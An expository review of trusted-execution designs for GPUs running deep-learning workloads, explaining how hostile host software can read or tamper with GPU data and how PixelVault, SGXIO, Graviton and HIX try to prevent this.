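# Isolated execution on commodity GPUs for protecting deep-learning workloads

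## How a GPU is controlled and why its data is exposed

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. GPUs do much of the arithmetic in deep learning, both for training neural networks and for using them. A GPU sits in a host, a machine with an ordinary processor, main memory and an operating system, and software on the host sends it all its work. In a data centre, the host usually belongs to a cloud company, and a hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones, often runs beneath the customer's operating system.

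Isolated execution means running a program so that other software on the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor, cannot read its data or change what it does. Some processors have offered this for years, but commodity GPUs are sold without built-in protection against the host. In *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (2019), Jang, Tang and colleagues from KAIST and Columbia University proposed a way to bring isolation to such GPUs, called HIX (Heterogeneous Isolated eXecution). NVIDIA has since built protection into some of its products, beginning with the H100.

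*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists the data at risk during inference (running a trained model): the model's weights, the prompts, the generated text, the activations (intermediate values that each layer of the network passes to the next) and the KV cache (intermediate values that a language model keeps for the text so far). During training, the training data is also at risk. The weights and the computation also need protection from tampering, because someone who can alter either can make the model give wrong answers.

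### From the program to the GPU and back

A clinic might rent a server and run a language model on it to summarise patients' records. Its program reaches the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), a proposal for GPUs with built-in isolation, describes how such a program is set up on the GPU. The CUDA runtime library creates a context, which consists of an address space on the GPU, queues for commands, and the GPU kernels, which are the programs that will multiply the model's matrices. The driver allocates GPU memory for the context and fills in the GPU's page tables, which translate the addresses a kernel uses into physical locations in that memory. On a commodity GPU, the privileged part of the driver belongs to the operating system. Whoever controls the operating system can therefore load a different kernel from the one the clinic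 chose, or map the clinic's GPU memory into a second program's context and read it there.

The program next reads the weights from disk into main memory and gives the GPU their address. A copy engine on the GPU then fetches them over PCIe, the link between processor and GPU, using direct memory access (DMA), so the processor doesn't have to copy the data. The prompt takes the same route, as does every batch of training examples. While the data is in main memory, the operating system can copy or alter it.

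Many machines have an address-translation unit for devices, the IOMMU, on this route. According to the Linux kernel's *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, by Miller, Henderson and Jelinek, a driver asks the operating system for an address that the device can use, the operating system sets up any mapping that the IOMMU needs, and the IOMMU then translates each of the device's requests. *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2017) points out that the IOMMU is meant to protect main memory from faulty or malicious devices, that its use is optional, and that the operating system configures it. A hostile operating system can therefore point the mapping at a buffer of its own, so that the GPU computes on data the attacker chose or delivers its results to the attacker.

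To start the computation, the host accesses the GPU's registers through memory-mapped I/O (MMIO), which assigns memory addresses to a device's registers and memory so that software can control the device by reading and writing those addresses. When the program writes to one, the processor's memory management unit (MMU) translates the address, and the processor recognises that it lies outside main memory. The root complex, which connects the processor to the PCIe devices, then wraps the write in a packet and routes it to the GPU. Registers in the root complex and the devices hold the address ranges that determine the route. The machine's firmware sets these registers at start-up, but as Jang and colleagues explain, privileged software can rewrite them later. It can also change the page tables so that the program's writes go to memory the attacker controls, or emulate a GPU in software and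 have the program communicate with that instead. MMIO also gives the host access to GPU memory, where a commodity GPU keeps its data in plaintext, so the operating system can read the weights, activations and KV cache directly.

Commands take a separate route, which Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) traced in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*. Part of NVIDIA's driver runs inside the program. It translates each request into GPU commands, writes them to a command buffer and adds an entry with the buffer's address and length to a queue. It then writes to a "doorbell" register over MMIO, which prompts the GPU to fetch the entry and the commands. To launch a kernel, the commands must include the address of its code and parameters such as the addresses of its inputs. An attacker who changes a single address can make the GPU run a different kernel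 or multiply by different weights, and the clinic would receive a summary that looks like any other.

Yan and colleagues were studying performance, but their method also shows how much the host's kernel can observe. To save time, the user-space driver writes to the doorbell register without calling the operating system. However, the operating system must first map that register into the program's address space, and the researchers modified NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver at this step. Their version mapped an ordinary page of memory instead and set a hardware watchpoint on it, so that every write paused the program. The modified driver then looked up the queue, followed the GPU's page tables to the command buffer, recorded the complete commands and passed the write on to the real register. NVIDIA's closed-source code needed no change and did not detect the interception. A hostile operating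 system could pause the program at the same point and edit the commands before they reach the GPU.

When the GPU finishes, it writes an agreed value to an agreed address. The program waits for that value, copies the result back to main memory by DMA and turns it into text. At this stage the host can read or replace the result, or write the agreed value too early so that the program copies an unfinished result.

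A hypervisor has the same powers one level further down, since it decides which memory and devices each virtual machine receives. Newer hardware does not protect against this by default. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that an untrusted hypervisor can leak data transferred between the processor and GPU whenever the GPU's confidential mode is off.

### What a trusted execution environment protects

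A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected place to run code that the operating system and hypervisor cannot read or alter. HIX builds on Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE that protects part of a single process. Intel calls this part an enclave. *Innovative Instructions and Software Model for Isolated Execution* (McKeen, Alexandrovich and colleagues, 2013) explains how SGX works. The processor sets aside a region of main memory, divides it into 4-kilobyte pages and blocks all access to an enclave's pages from outside that enclave. The enclave's data are in plaintext inside the processor package, but the processor encrypts them whenever they leave for main memory and adds a check against tampering and replay.

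Encryption alone is not enough, because the operating system still allocates the protected pages and maintains the page tables. It could swap two pages without reading them, making the enclave mistake one piece of data for another. The processor therefore keeps its own table, the enclave page cache map, which no software can access. Each protected page has an entry that records which enclave owns the page, the virtual address at which that enclave may use it, and whether the enclave may read, write or execute it. When the processor translates an address to a protected page, it compares the operating system's page table with this entry and blocks the access if they disagree.

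The clinic also needs to know that the enclave runs the right code on a genuine processor. Attestation gives it signed evidence of this. While the operating system loads an enclave, the processor computes a hash over the contents of the pages, their positions and their security flags. This hash is the enclave's measurement, and any change to the code gives a different one. Anati, Gueron and colleagues (2013), in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, describe two ways of using it:

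- Local attestation works between two enclaves on one machine. Enclave A asks the processor for a report that contains A's measurement and a cryptographic checksum. Only the processor and the receiving enclave, B, can obtain the key for that checksum. B recomputes it, and if it matches, B knows that A runs on the same machine and can see from the measurement which code A contains.
- Remote attestation convinces someone elsewhere. The customer sends a fresh challenge, and the enclave puts its answer and a new public key into a report. A special enclave from Intel, the Quoting Enclave, verifies the report and replaces the checksum with a signature that outsiders can check. The customer verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value and only then sends secrets, encrypted with the new key.

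Secrets must be sent to the enclave only after attestation, because the untrusted operating system loads the enclave's first code and data and therefore knows them (Costan and Devadas, *Intel SGX Explained*).

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For SGX, Anati and colleagues include the processor's hardware and firmware and the software inside the enclave. Designers try to keep the TCB small because a flaw in any part of it can undo the protection. But size is a rough measure, and Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, consider it unreasonable to compare two designs by TCB size alone.

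Confidential virtual machines, such as those provided by Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, extend this kind of protection to a whole virtual machine. They leave the hypervisor and the host's operating system outside the TCB, as *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains for Intel's version. The customer no longer has to split a program into trusted and untrusted parts, but must trust everything inside the virtual machine, including its operating system.

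### Why the protection ends at the processor

If the clinic moves its program into an SGX enclave, the GPU cannot fetch the weights from there, because SGX blocks DMA to enclave memory from every device and treats such a request as a reference to nonexistent memory. According to Cheng and colleagues, TDX also excludes peripheral devices and accelerators from its trust boundary. A virtual machine may share some memory with them, but TDX does not protect the shared memory.

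*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes an established way around this for disks and network cards. The program encrypts its data inside the protected memory and copies the result to a bounce buffer, which is unprotected memory that the device can read. Disks and network cards don't need the key because they only store the data or pass them on, but a GPU has to calculate with them. Gu and colleagues conclude that code and data must end up in plaintext in GPU memory, and that protection must extend to that memory.

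Sending a commodity GPU encrypted data together with a kernel that decrypts them does not protect the data from a hostile host. The key must be somewhere in the GPU, and the host can read GPU memory over MMIO or replace the decrypting kernel with one that leaks the key. The enclave's attestation does not help, because it covers the code in the enclave but does not establish which GPU is at the other end of the link, or whether there is a real one. Volos and colleagues note that when a program multiplies two matrices, an attacker with privileged access to the server can easily recover the matrices and the result even if the program runs in an enclave.

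### Three attackers

What a design has to withstand depends on who is attacking, and three attackers recur in the literature.

HIX addresses the threat of hostile host software. The attacker, either a dishonest operator or an intruder who found a flaw in that software, controls the operating system, the hypervisor and the drivers. The TDX threat model also includes control of the firmware that starts the machine. Such an attacker can always switch the machine off or refuse to run a job, so HIX, Graviton and TDX are designed to protect secrecy and integrity, but not to guarantee that the work will get done.

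Someone with physical access, such as a data-centre technician, can also insert a small device called an interposer into a memory or PCIe connection to observe or alter the traffic. SGX encrypts main memory for this reason. Volos and colleagues trust the memory of server GPUs because it shares a package with the GPU chip, which makes tapping the connection extremely difficult. Jang and colleagues do not defend against physical attacks on either the PCIe link or GPU memory, and call this an inherent trade-off of leaving the GPU unmodified.

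Another tenant on the same GPU runs kernels there but has no special rights on the host. The driver normally keeps tenants apart by giving each a separate context, but this separation has had gaps. Wang and Oswald note that GPUs have historically tended to leave data in memory, where the next program can find it. On NVIDIA GPUs older than the Volta generation, the Multi-Process Service put different users' kernels into one address space, so one user's kernel could read another's data. Multi-Instance GPU, which arrived with the A100, separates tenants more strictly by giving each its own share of the cores, memory and cache.

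A tenant may be able to take control of the host. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* reports on GPUBreach, a 2026 attack in which an ordinary GPU program took over a whole workstation in under 20 seconds. A tenant who does this gains the powers of hostile host software.

Side channels, leaks through timing or shared hardware, are open to all three attackers. HIX and Graviton both exclude them.

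### Three places for a guard

Any protection for the GPU needs a component that the host's software cannot override and that controls access to the GPU's registers and memory. Researchers have put this component in three places.

Graviton builds its protection into the GPU. The unit that receives commands also tracks which program owns which memory. The driver must request every change through this unit and can no longer write to the page tables directly. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs also have their protection on the chip. Hardware placed there is close to the data, can hold a secret key from the factory and can encrypt everything that crosses the link to the GPU. Only the GPU's maker can add it, however, so Volos and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft and the University of Lisbon, had to emulate Graviton's new hardware functions.

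The host's software sends commands to the GPU through the processor and root complex, so a guard placed there can let one trusted program's commands through and block the rest, as HIX does. Because the guard needs no special features in the device, Jang and colleagues expect it to work for other accelerators on the same kind of link. It doesn't control the wires beyond the root complex, so an attacker with physical access can bypass it.

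A separate device on the link between the processor and the GPU can filter or encrypt the packets they exchange. Neither chip has to change, but the customer has to trust one more device, and the connection from that device to the GPU still needs to be secured.

When papers in this field call a GPU "unmodified" or "commodity", they usually mean the GPU alone, and the rest of the machine may need changes. HIX leaves the GPU's chip untouched, but it needs new processor instructions, an extra check in the MMU and a root complex that can lock its routing. The processor in the team's test machine had none of these, so they emulated them in software. Owners of commodity GPUs can quickly install a new driver themselves, but they depend on Intel to add instructions to an Intel processor.

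## 2014 to 2018: First attempts, and the proposal to change the GPU

### Hiding keys in an unmodified GPU

In 2014, Vasiliadis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues proposed *PixelVault*, which keeps a web server's cryptographic keys in a GPU without changing any hardware. The Heartbleed bug had just let attackers read private keys out of servers' memory. A GPU on its own card has cores and memory physically separate from the processor's, and the team hoped this separation would protect the keys even from an attacker who controlled the whole host.

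Since the host can read GPU memory, PixelVault kept plaintext keys only in the storage registers inside the GPU's cores, which have no address, unlike the control registers that the host uses over MMIO. A GPU kernel ran in an endless loop, reading requests from a shared region of main memory, encrypting or decrypting the data and writing back the result. According to the team, an attacker could not pause this kernel to inspect it, and stopping it would erase the keys. The team also loaded the kernel's code into the GPU's instruction cache and then erased the code from GPU memory so that the host could not replace it. Additional keys stayed in GPU memory, encrypted with a master key that never left the registers. The design assumed a clean start, in which an administrator loaded the code and the master key before the machine went online.

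The prototype ran on an NVIDIA GTX 480 and was fast when it processed many requests at once. It performed about 24,900 RSA decryptions per second in batches of 8,192 messages, compared with about 1,630 on the CPU, but only 15 per second when it processed messages one at a time.

PixelVault's security depended on GPU behavior that NVIDIA had documented little of, so the team tested what it could. For example, it filled the registers with a known value, started a second kernel and found only zeros. In 2017, Zhu and colleagues retested PixelVault's assumptions on GPUs of the same generation and the next, and refuted three of them. They found undocumented control registers that empty the instruction cache, which makes the GPU fetch its code from memory again. They used these to turn a running kernel's additions into subtractions. With a modified debugger, they read the registers of a kernel that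 had already ended, as long as another kernel from the same program was still running. They also paused a running kernel that held an AES key in its registers, as PixelVault did, and read the key.

These experiments used small stand-ins for PixelVault, but any one of the three failures would expose its master key. The third shows the flaw in the approach most clearly. Under CUDA 4.2, which PixelVault used, nobody could attach a debugger to a running kernel unless it had been compiled for debugging. The restriction existed because the software lacked a feature, though it looked like a property of the hardware, and NVIDIA added that feature in CUDA 5.0. Zhu and colleagues concluded that GPUs are unsuitable as secure coprocessors because manufacturers disclose little about how GPUs work and can change it at any time.

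Even if PixelVault had been secure, it would have been of little use for deep learning. Each thread on its GPU had at most 63 registers of 32 bits, and the code had to fit into a 32-kilobyte cache. A neural network's weights and activations need far more space, so they have to be stored in GPU memory.

### A trusted hypervisor between enclave and device

In *SGXIO*, Weiser and Werner (2017) put the protection on the host instead. They wanted to protect personal computer users, for instance from malware that records keystrokes during online banking. SGX protects the banking program's enclave, but keyboard input and screen output still pass through the operating system.

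SGXIO adds a small trusted hypervisor that confines the operating system to a virtual machine. The hypervisor runs each protected device's driver in a separate enclave outside that virtual machine and gives the driver exclusive access to the device. It also configures the IOMMU so that no other device can reach the driver's memory by DMA. The program's enclave and the driver's enclave identify each other through local attestation, agree on a key and exchange encrypted data through the operating system, which can't read it. The design works on an ordinary notebook with SGX and a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records which software the machine loaded at start-up.

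SGX treats all software outside an enclave as untrusted, so an enclave cannot use it to check whether a hypervisor is trustworthy. In SGXIO, a special enclave checks the TPM's signed record and then confirms to the drivers that the hypervisor can be trusted. An attacker could start a second copy of a driver's enclave, with the same measurement as the original, inside the untrusted virtual machine and forward the genuine record to it. Weiser and Werner prevent this by hiding the TPM and the special enclave from the virtual machine, so that only drivers started by the hypervisor can get the confirmation.

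The hypervisor becomes part of the TCB, and the authors recommend seL4, a very small operating-system kernel whose developers have proved its correctness mathematically. They exclude physical attacks because they want to protect the person at the keyboard. That makes sense for a laptop, but a customer who rents a server cannot control who has physical access to it.

Jang and colleagues rejected this route for HIX because it was slow. They argue that SGXIO relies on device virtualization, which has a high overhead on GPUs, and cite two studies as evidence. One of them, *GPUvm* (Suzuki, Kato and colleagues, 2014), lets several virtual machines share a GPU through the hypervisor. Even its optimised version, in which the virtual machine's software cooperates with the hypervisor, was two to three times slower than using the GPU directly. Full virtualization, which needs no such cooperation, was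 slower still because it requires more MMIO operations.

These numbers make the objection look stronger than it is. In *A Full GPU Virtualization Solution with Mediated Pass-Through* (2014), Tian, Dong and Cowperthwaite reached up to 95% of native performance by letting virtual machines use the performance-critical parts of the GPU directly and intercepting only privileged operations. SGXIO also gives a device to a single driver, which is closer to direct use than to the sharing that Suzuki and colleagues measured. But Weiser and Werner did not test SGXIO on GPU computing, so its performance there remained unknown.

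### Graviton takes the page tables away from the driver

Volos and colleagues presented the third proposal, Graviton, in 2018. It changes the GPU and assumes a stronger attacker than SGXIO or HIX does. This attacker controls all the host's software, and also has physical access to the server and can tap both the PCIe link and the connection to main memory. The design trusts the processor and GPU packages and their firmware.

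Graviton doesn't encrypt GPU memory, so its protection against physical attack depends on where that memory is. An attacker can fairly easily tap the copper traces on the circuit board that connect main memory to the processor. In the server GPUs that Volos and colleagues had in mind, the memory chips are stacked inside the GPU's package and connect to the cores through silicon, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap the connection. The researchers acknowledge that whoever assembles the package could still hide a malicious chip between the GPU and its memory. This protection also doesn't extend to cards whose memory chips sit outside the package.

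Trusting this memory keeps the design simple. Encrypting it and checking it for tampering would take up memory capacity and bandwidth, and checking every address translation, as SGX does, would slow the GPU badly. Graviton leaves the cores, the GPU's memory management unit and the memory controller unchanged. It changes the unit that handles PCIe traffic and especially the command processor, which fetches commands from the queues and passes them to the parts of the GPU that compute and copy data.

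On an ordinary GPU, the driver both chooses a program's physical pages and writes them into the page tables, so a hostile driver can give one program's pages to another. Dividing the memory permanently among programs would prevent this but leave much of it idle. Graviton still lets the driver choose the pages but requires it to send page-table updates through the command processor.

Before it makes a change, the command processor consults a table that neither the host nor any GPU kernel can access. For every 4-kilobyte page of protected memory, the table records the owner, whether the page is free, how many command queues share it and whether releasing it requires the owner's permission. On a GPU with 6 gigabytes of memory, the table takes up 12 megabytes, or about 0.2%. With its help, Graviton enforces four rules for each page that holds a protected program's code, data or page tables:

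- No other context can map the page.
- Nobody can unmap it without authorisation from the user who holds the context's key.
- Untrusted software on the host cannot access it over MMIO.
- It must be cleared before another context receives it.

If a program crashes, the second rule leaves nothing to authorise the release of its memory. The command processor therefore also accepts unauthorised requests to destroy a context, but it clears the context's pages before anything else can use them. A hostile driver can use this to end a job, but gets no information by doing so.

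### Multiplying two matrices

Volos and colleagues explain their design with a short CUDA program that multiplies two matrices. The programmer only has to link it against Graviton's version of the CUDA runtime. Both must run either in a TEE on the CPU or on a machine at the customer's premises. Volos and colleagues list removing the dependency on a CPU TEE as future work, although Wang and Oswald write that Graviton avoids the need for one.

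1. **Creating the context.** The runtime generates a key pair and sends the public key to the GPU. The command processor creates a secure context bound to this key, generates a session key and encrypts it with the public key. It returns the result with a signed statement of its firmware version and whether debugging is enabled. The signature traces back to a secret that the manufacturer burned into the chip, so an emulated GPU could not produce it. Only the runtime can decrypt the session key.

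2. **Allocating memory.** The driver picks pages for A, B and C, and the command processor checks that they are free and records their owner. It then returns a summary of the new mappings with a checksum that requires the session key. From this, the runtime can verify that the driver chose pages in the protected part of GPU memory.

3. **Loading a decryption kernel.** The runtime copies a kernel that checks and decrypts data to the GPU. The code is not secret and travels in plaintext, but someone could alter it on the way. The runtime therefore requests a measurement of the pages that now hold the kernel and compares it with a hash computed in the TEE.

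4. **Copying the matrices.** The runtime encrypts A and B with a fresh key and places the encrypted copies in ordinary main memory, from which the GPU fetches them by DMA. It then launches the decryption kernel through an encrypted command that contains the data's key and expected checksum. If the checksum matches, the kernel overwrites the encrypted matrices with plaintext.

5. **Multiplying.** The multiplication kernel's code reaches the GPU in the same way as the matrices. The launch command, with the addresses of A, B and C, is encrypted with the session key. Each command's encryption also depends on a running counter, so the GPU detects it if someone drops, repeats or reorders commands.

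6. **Returning the result.** C travels back to the TEE under encryption. The runtime clears the three matrices from GPU memory and sends the command processor a checksum that authorises the release of their pages.

A hostile host cannot subvert this decryption kernel as it could on a commodity GPU. The measurement would reveal a replaced kernel, the key arrives inside an encrypted command, and the host cannot access the kernel's working memory. Because the kernel decrypts in software, a programmer can also change the cipher without new hardware.

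### What the emulated prototype measured

Volos and colleagues could not reprogram the command processor of a real GPU, so they emulated their new commands. They used two NVIDIA cards, a GTX 780 and a GTX Titan Black, with open-source drivers and an open-source CUDA runtime, and reported results for the Titan Black. Their software translated each new command into existing ones that made the GPU interrupt the host. A handler in the host's kernel then reconstructed the command and carried it out by reading and writing GPU memory over MMIO.

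The paper reports an overhead of 17 to 33%, based on three programs. Training and testing a small image-recognition network on the CIFAR-10 dataset took 17% longer, and training a network that compresses and reconstructs handwritten digits from MNIST took 33% longer. The third program, which calculates option prices and involves no machine learning, took 26% longer.

The 17% figure is an estimate for a GPU with a hardware decryption engine, which the actual GPU lacked. The researchers sent the commands to the GPU in plaintext and added the delay that such an engine would cause. With decryption in software, the Cifar-10 program was 73% slower at startup, 57% slower in testing and 53% slower in training. The network launches many short kernels, and each protected launch added about 9 microseconds. Copying slowed the MNIST network more, because it computes less for each batch of data it receives.

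Protection made copying much slower in general. Moving 64 megabytes to the GPU took 177 milliseconds with protection and 11 without, mostly because the processor had no special instructions for the hash function and the GPU had none for the cipher. At these rates, loading 10 gigabytes of weights would take about 28 seconds instead of two. The slowdown would be negligible for a program that loads its model once and uses it for hours, but not for one that constantly moves data in and out.

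Emulation probably overstates some of this overhead, because a real command processor would access its ownership table directly, while the prototype had to go through an interrupt and across the PCIe link. However, the researchers did not run the program and the runtime inside SGX, so the measurements exclude any overhead the enclave would add.

The experiment shows that existing CUDA programs can run with the new commands and gives a rough idea of their speed. It cannot test the protection, because the code that enforced the rules ran in the host's kernel, which Graviton assumes the attacker controls. The case for Graviton's security therefore rests on the design and on the assumption that a manufacturer would build it correctly. The prototype also provides little evidence about large models that need several GPUs, because Graviton leaves protected communication between GPUs for later work.

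Volos and colleagues describe the hardware changes as fairly simple, but only a GPU maker could build them, and cloud companies and their customers could not add them to GPUs they already had. In January 2021, more than two years after Graviton, *secureTF* (2021) still described trusted computing on GPUs as commercially unavailable. The system protected TensorFlow machine learning by running it in SGX enclaves on the processor, and could have used a GPU only by assuming that the GPU and its link were secure. NVIDIA extended TEEs to its GPUs in 2023, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). HIX, which Jang and colleagues developed in parallel with Graviton, avoids this dependence on GPU makers.

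## 2019: How HIX isolates an unmodified GPU

HIX enforces isolation in the processor and the root complex, which allow only one trusted program to access the GPU. Data in GPU memory can therefore stay in plaintext. *Secure I/O architecture for isolated heterogeneous computing with hardware assisted trusted execution*, a KAIST master's thesis from February 2018, describes an earlier version of the design.

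### Moving the driver into an enclave

The trusted program in HIX is the GPU enclave, which runs as a separate process outside the operating system's kernel. Jang and colleagues move the functions that control the GPU from the operating system's driver into this enclave. SGX protects an enclave's memory but cannot reserve a device for it, so HIX adds this ability. Only the GPU enclave can access the GPU's MMIO region, the range of addresses that map to the GPU's registers and memory.

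The rest of the driver stays in the operating system, where it provides services such as assigning virtual addresses to the MMIO region. Wang and Oswald therefore list HIX's driver as only partly inside an enclave. A hostile operating system could assign the wrong addresses, so the processor checks the addresses before any program can use them.

The customer's program, such as the clinic's, runs in its own enclave, called the user enclave, and never accesses the GPU directly. It calls a library inside the user enclave whose functions are almost identical to those of CUDA's driver interface. The library passes each request to the GPU enclave, which sends the corresponding command to the GPU.

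### Registering the GPU

To protect the MMIO region, the processor has to know its physical addresses, the virtual addresses at which the GPU enclave will use them, and which enclave that is. HIX supplies this information through two new instructions, EGCREATE and EGADD. They fill two tables that the processor keeps in SGX's protected memory, where no software can read or change them. All four have a counterpart in SGX:

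| SGX, for enclave memory | HIX, for the GPU | Purpose in HIX |
|---|---|---|
| ECREATE | EGCREATE | Creates a GPU enclave and assigns it a GPU |
| EADD | EGADD | Registers addresses in the GPU's MMIO region |
| SGX enclave control structure (SECS) | GPU enclave control structure (GECS) | Records which GPU enclave owns which GPU |
| Enclave page cache map (EPCM) | Trusted GPU MMIO region (TGMR) table | Records the virtual and physical addresses that belong together |

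Every PCIe device has a number made up of its bus, device and function numbers, such as 01:00.0. A process gets the GPU's number from the root complex and executes EGCREATE with it. The processor checks that the number belongs to a real GPU that no other GPU enclave owns, then records the number and the new enclave's ID in the GECS.

EGADD then registers pairs of virtual and physical addresses. An attacker might try to register a false pair, such as one that leads to a different device, so the processor checks that the virtual address lies in the GPU enclave's own range and that the physical address belongs to the enclave's GPU. It adds the pair to the TGMR table only if both checks pass.

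A hostile operating system could also start its own enclave and claim the GPU before the proper driver does. Neither instruction prevents this, because the processor does not check whether an enclave's code is trustworthy. But the attacker's enclave would have a different measurement, so a customer who checks the measurement would not send it any data.

### Locking the route

An attacker who can rewrite the routing registers can divert the trusted driver's commands to another device, even if the page tables are correct. In their conference talk, Jang and colleagues give an example in which packets for addresses 0x24 to 0x4f go to the GPU and packets for 0x04 to 0x0f go to a device that the attacker controls. If the attacker swaps the two ranges, the driver still writes to the right physical address, but its commands arrive at the attacker's device.

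HIX prevents this with MMIO lockdown, which begins when a process executes EGCREATE. The root complex then checks every request to write to a device's configuration registers. Each packet gives the target device's number and the register's position, so the root complex can tell whether the write would change the address map or the routing. If it would, the root complex discards the packet. In a second example from the talk, a privileged process tries to move the GPU from addresses 0x1000 to 0x1fff to addresses 0x2000 to 0x2fff, and the root complex blocks the request before it reaches the GPU. The lock also covers any switches between the root complex and the GPU, since they have routing registers too. PCI-SIG, which maintains the PCIe standard, later included a comparable lock in its TDISP protocol.

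The lock preserves whatever the registers contain, including a false route that an attacker set up beforehand. HIX therefore includes the registers' values in the GPU enclave's measurement, and the GPU enclave validates the route while it starts. Whoever checks the values must know the correct ones for that machine, because firmware can assign different addresses on different machines.

Jang and colleagues also found that the lock blocks a legitimate way to find the size of a device's MMIO region, in which software writes all ones to the register that holds the region's address and reads back the result. They suggest that the root complex could make an exception for this value. But the exception would also have to let software restore the old address afterwards, as it normally does, or the GPU would be left without its proper address.

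### Checking each address translation

The operating system still maintains the page tables, so the processor must check them against the registered addresses. It does this at the point where SGX already checks enclave memory. *Intel SGX Protection Mechanism* (2017), a summary on Insu Jang's website, explains that one address translation can require up to 20 memory accesses. The processor therefore keeps recent translations in a cache called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). When a translation is not in the TLB, a hardware unit called the page-table walker finds it in the page tables and adds it.

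SGX makes its checks before the page-table walker adds an address translation to the TLB, but only for addresses in protected memory. A GPU's addresses lie outside that memory, so ordinary SGX would let any program use them if the operating system mapped them into that program's address space.

For the GPU's MMIO region, HIX adds four comparisons. The walker admits a new entry to the TLB only if all of them succeed:

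1. The ID of the running enclave matches the GPU's owner in the GECS.
2. The virtual address in the new entry is the one that the GPU enclave requested.
3. This virtual address matches the one in the TGMR table.
4. The physical address in the new entry matches the one in the TGMR table.

Suppose enclave 2 owns GPU 01:00.0 and has registered a single 4-kilobyte page at virtual address 0x7000 and physical address 0x1000. The enclave writes a command to virtual address 0x7042. The TLB has no entry for this page, so the walker consults the page table and finds physical address 0x1000. Enclave 2 is running, the entry is for the requested page, and both addresses match the TGMR table, so the walker adds the entry to the TLB. The processor then sends the write to physical address 0x1042, and the root complex forwards it to the GPU along the locked route.

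Now suppose the operating system changes the page table so that virtual address 0x7000 leads to 0x9000, a page of main memory, to try to capture the GPU enclave's commands. The first three comparisons still succeed, but the fourth fails because the TGMR table lists 0x1000, so the processor denies the access. To detect this, the hardware has to search the table by virtual address as well, since 0x9000 on its own looks like ordinary memory.

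The operating system could also try to read the GPU's memory by mapping physical address 0x1000 into its own address space. The first comparison then fails because the program making the access is not enclave 2.

The processor makes these comparisons only when a translation is missing from the TLB, so repeated accesses to the same page need no further checks. If the operating system used the GPU before HIX started, a core's TLB may still hold old translations, which would bypass the comparisons. A processor with HIX would have to remove them when it registers the GPU, a requirement that Jang and colleagues do not discuss.

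### Cleaning the GPU

The GPU enclave now has sole control of the GPU, but earlier software may have left a program on it or altered its BIOS, the firmware that initialises the card. The enclave reads the BIOS from the address given in a PCIe register, measures it and verifies that it is genuine. It then resets the GPU to remove any malicious code.

These steps have to come after the registration and the lock. Otherwise the operating system could redirect the GPU enclave's read to a clean copy of the BIOS, or load a new program onto the GPU right after the reset.

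### Where trust in the GPU comes from

A commodity GPU may lack the kind of secret key that a Graviton GPU uses to prove its identity. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 51 designs that extend TEEs to accelerators and found that 34 of the 44 accelerators used in them had no support for attestation. One of the 34 is the GeForce GTX 580, the card in the HIX prototype. Their overview nevertheless lists HIX as having a hardware root of trust in the GPU. Jang and colleagues describe no such component, and their design does not depend on one.

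HIX relies on the host's hardware to establish trust in the GPU. The root complex reports only devices that are physically attached to it, so an attacker cannot pass off an emulated GPU as a real one. Once EGCREATE has accepted the device, the locked route ensures that the GPU enclave keeps communicating with it. The customer can get a signed statement from the processor about the GPU enclave's code, but no signature from the GPU. The customer therefore has to infer that a real GPU is present, since a genuine HIX processor would not have created the GPU enclave without one.

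This inference holds only if the root complex and any switches on the way to the GPU work correctly, so they belong to the TCB. It also can't show that the card is a real GPU, because someone with physical access could insert a device that imitates one and returns a clean copy of the BIOS when the GPU enclave reads it. HIX excludes physical attacks from its threat model and assumes that the GPU is trustworthy. A customer who doesn't want to rely on the data centre to prevent such a substitution needs a GPU that can authenticate itself.

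### Sharing a key with the GPU

The clinic's data still has to get from the user enclave to the GPU. SGX blocks DMA into enclave memory, and sending everything over MMIO would be slow, so the data passes through a bounce buffer in main memory that the two enclaves share. The data needs authenticated encryption while it is there, and both the user enclave and the GPU need the key.

The two enclaves begin with local attestation. Jang and colleagues expect the GPU's vendor to supply the GPU enclave's code, and the customer can confirm this through remote attestation. The enclaves then create a key with the Diffie-Hellman method, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a connection that others can read. Both know a large prime p and a base g. One party picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder of gᵃ after division by p, while the other picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ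 mod p. Each raises the value it receives to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder again, which gives both of them gᵃᵇ mod p. An eavesdropper sees only the two transmitted values and has no practical way to compute this result.

In HIX, the GPU is a third party to the exchange. Jang and colleagues don't list the individual messages, but the standard extension to three parties adds a second round. The GPU picks a secret c, and the parties pass values around the circle until each has one computed from the other two parties' secrets. The user enclave, for example, receives gᵇᶜ mod p and raises it to the power a to get gᵃᵇᶜ mod p. The GPU enclave and the GPU arrive at the same number, from which all three can derive a symmetric key, which both encrypts and decrypts.

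Diffie-Hellman does not authenticate the parties, so an attacker who can intercept the messages could agree on a separate key with each side, then read the data and pass it along. Local attestation prevents this between the enclaves. Between the GPU enclave and the GPU, HIX relies on the protected MMIO region, where only the GPU can reply. The user enclave has no direct connection to the GPU, so it has to trust the GPU enclave to pass on the GPU's part of the exchange unchanged.

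HIX encrypts messages with OCB-AES-128, which uses the AES cipher with a 128-bit key and a method called OCB. The sender gives OCB the key, the message and a nonce, a value that must be different for every message. OCB returns the encrypted message and a tag. The receiver decrypts the message with the same key and nonce and accepts it only if the tag is correct, so any change to the message causes an error. The nonce need not be random. *OCB*, a web page about the method, names a counter as a suitable choice, and HIX uses one that increases with each message. If the operating system records an encrypted patient file and submits it again later, the check fails because the receiver now uses a newer number.

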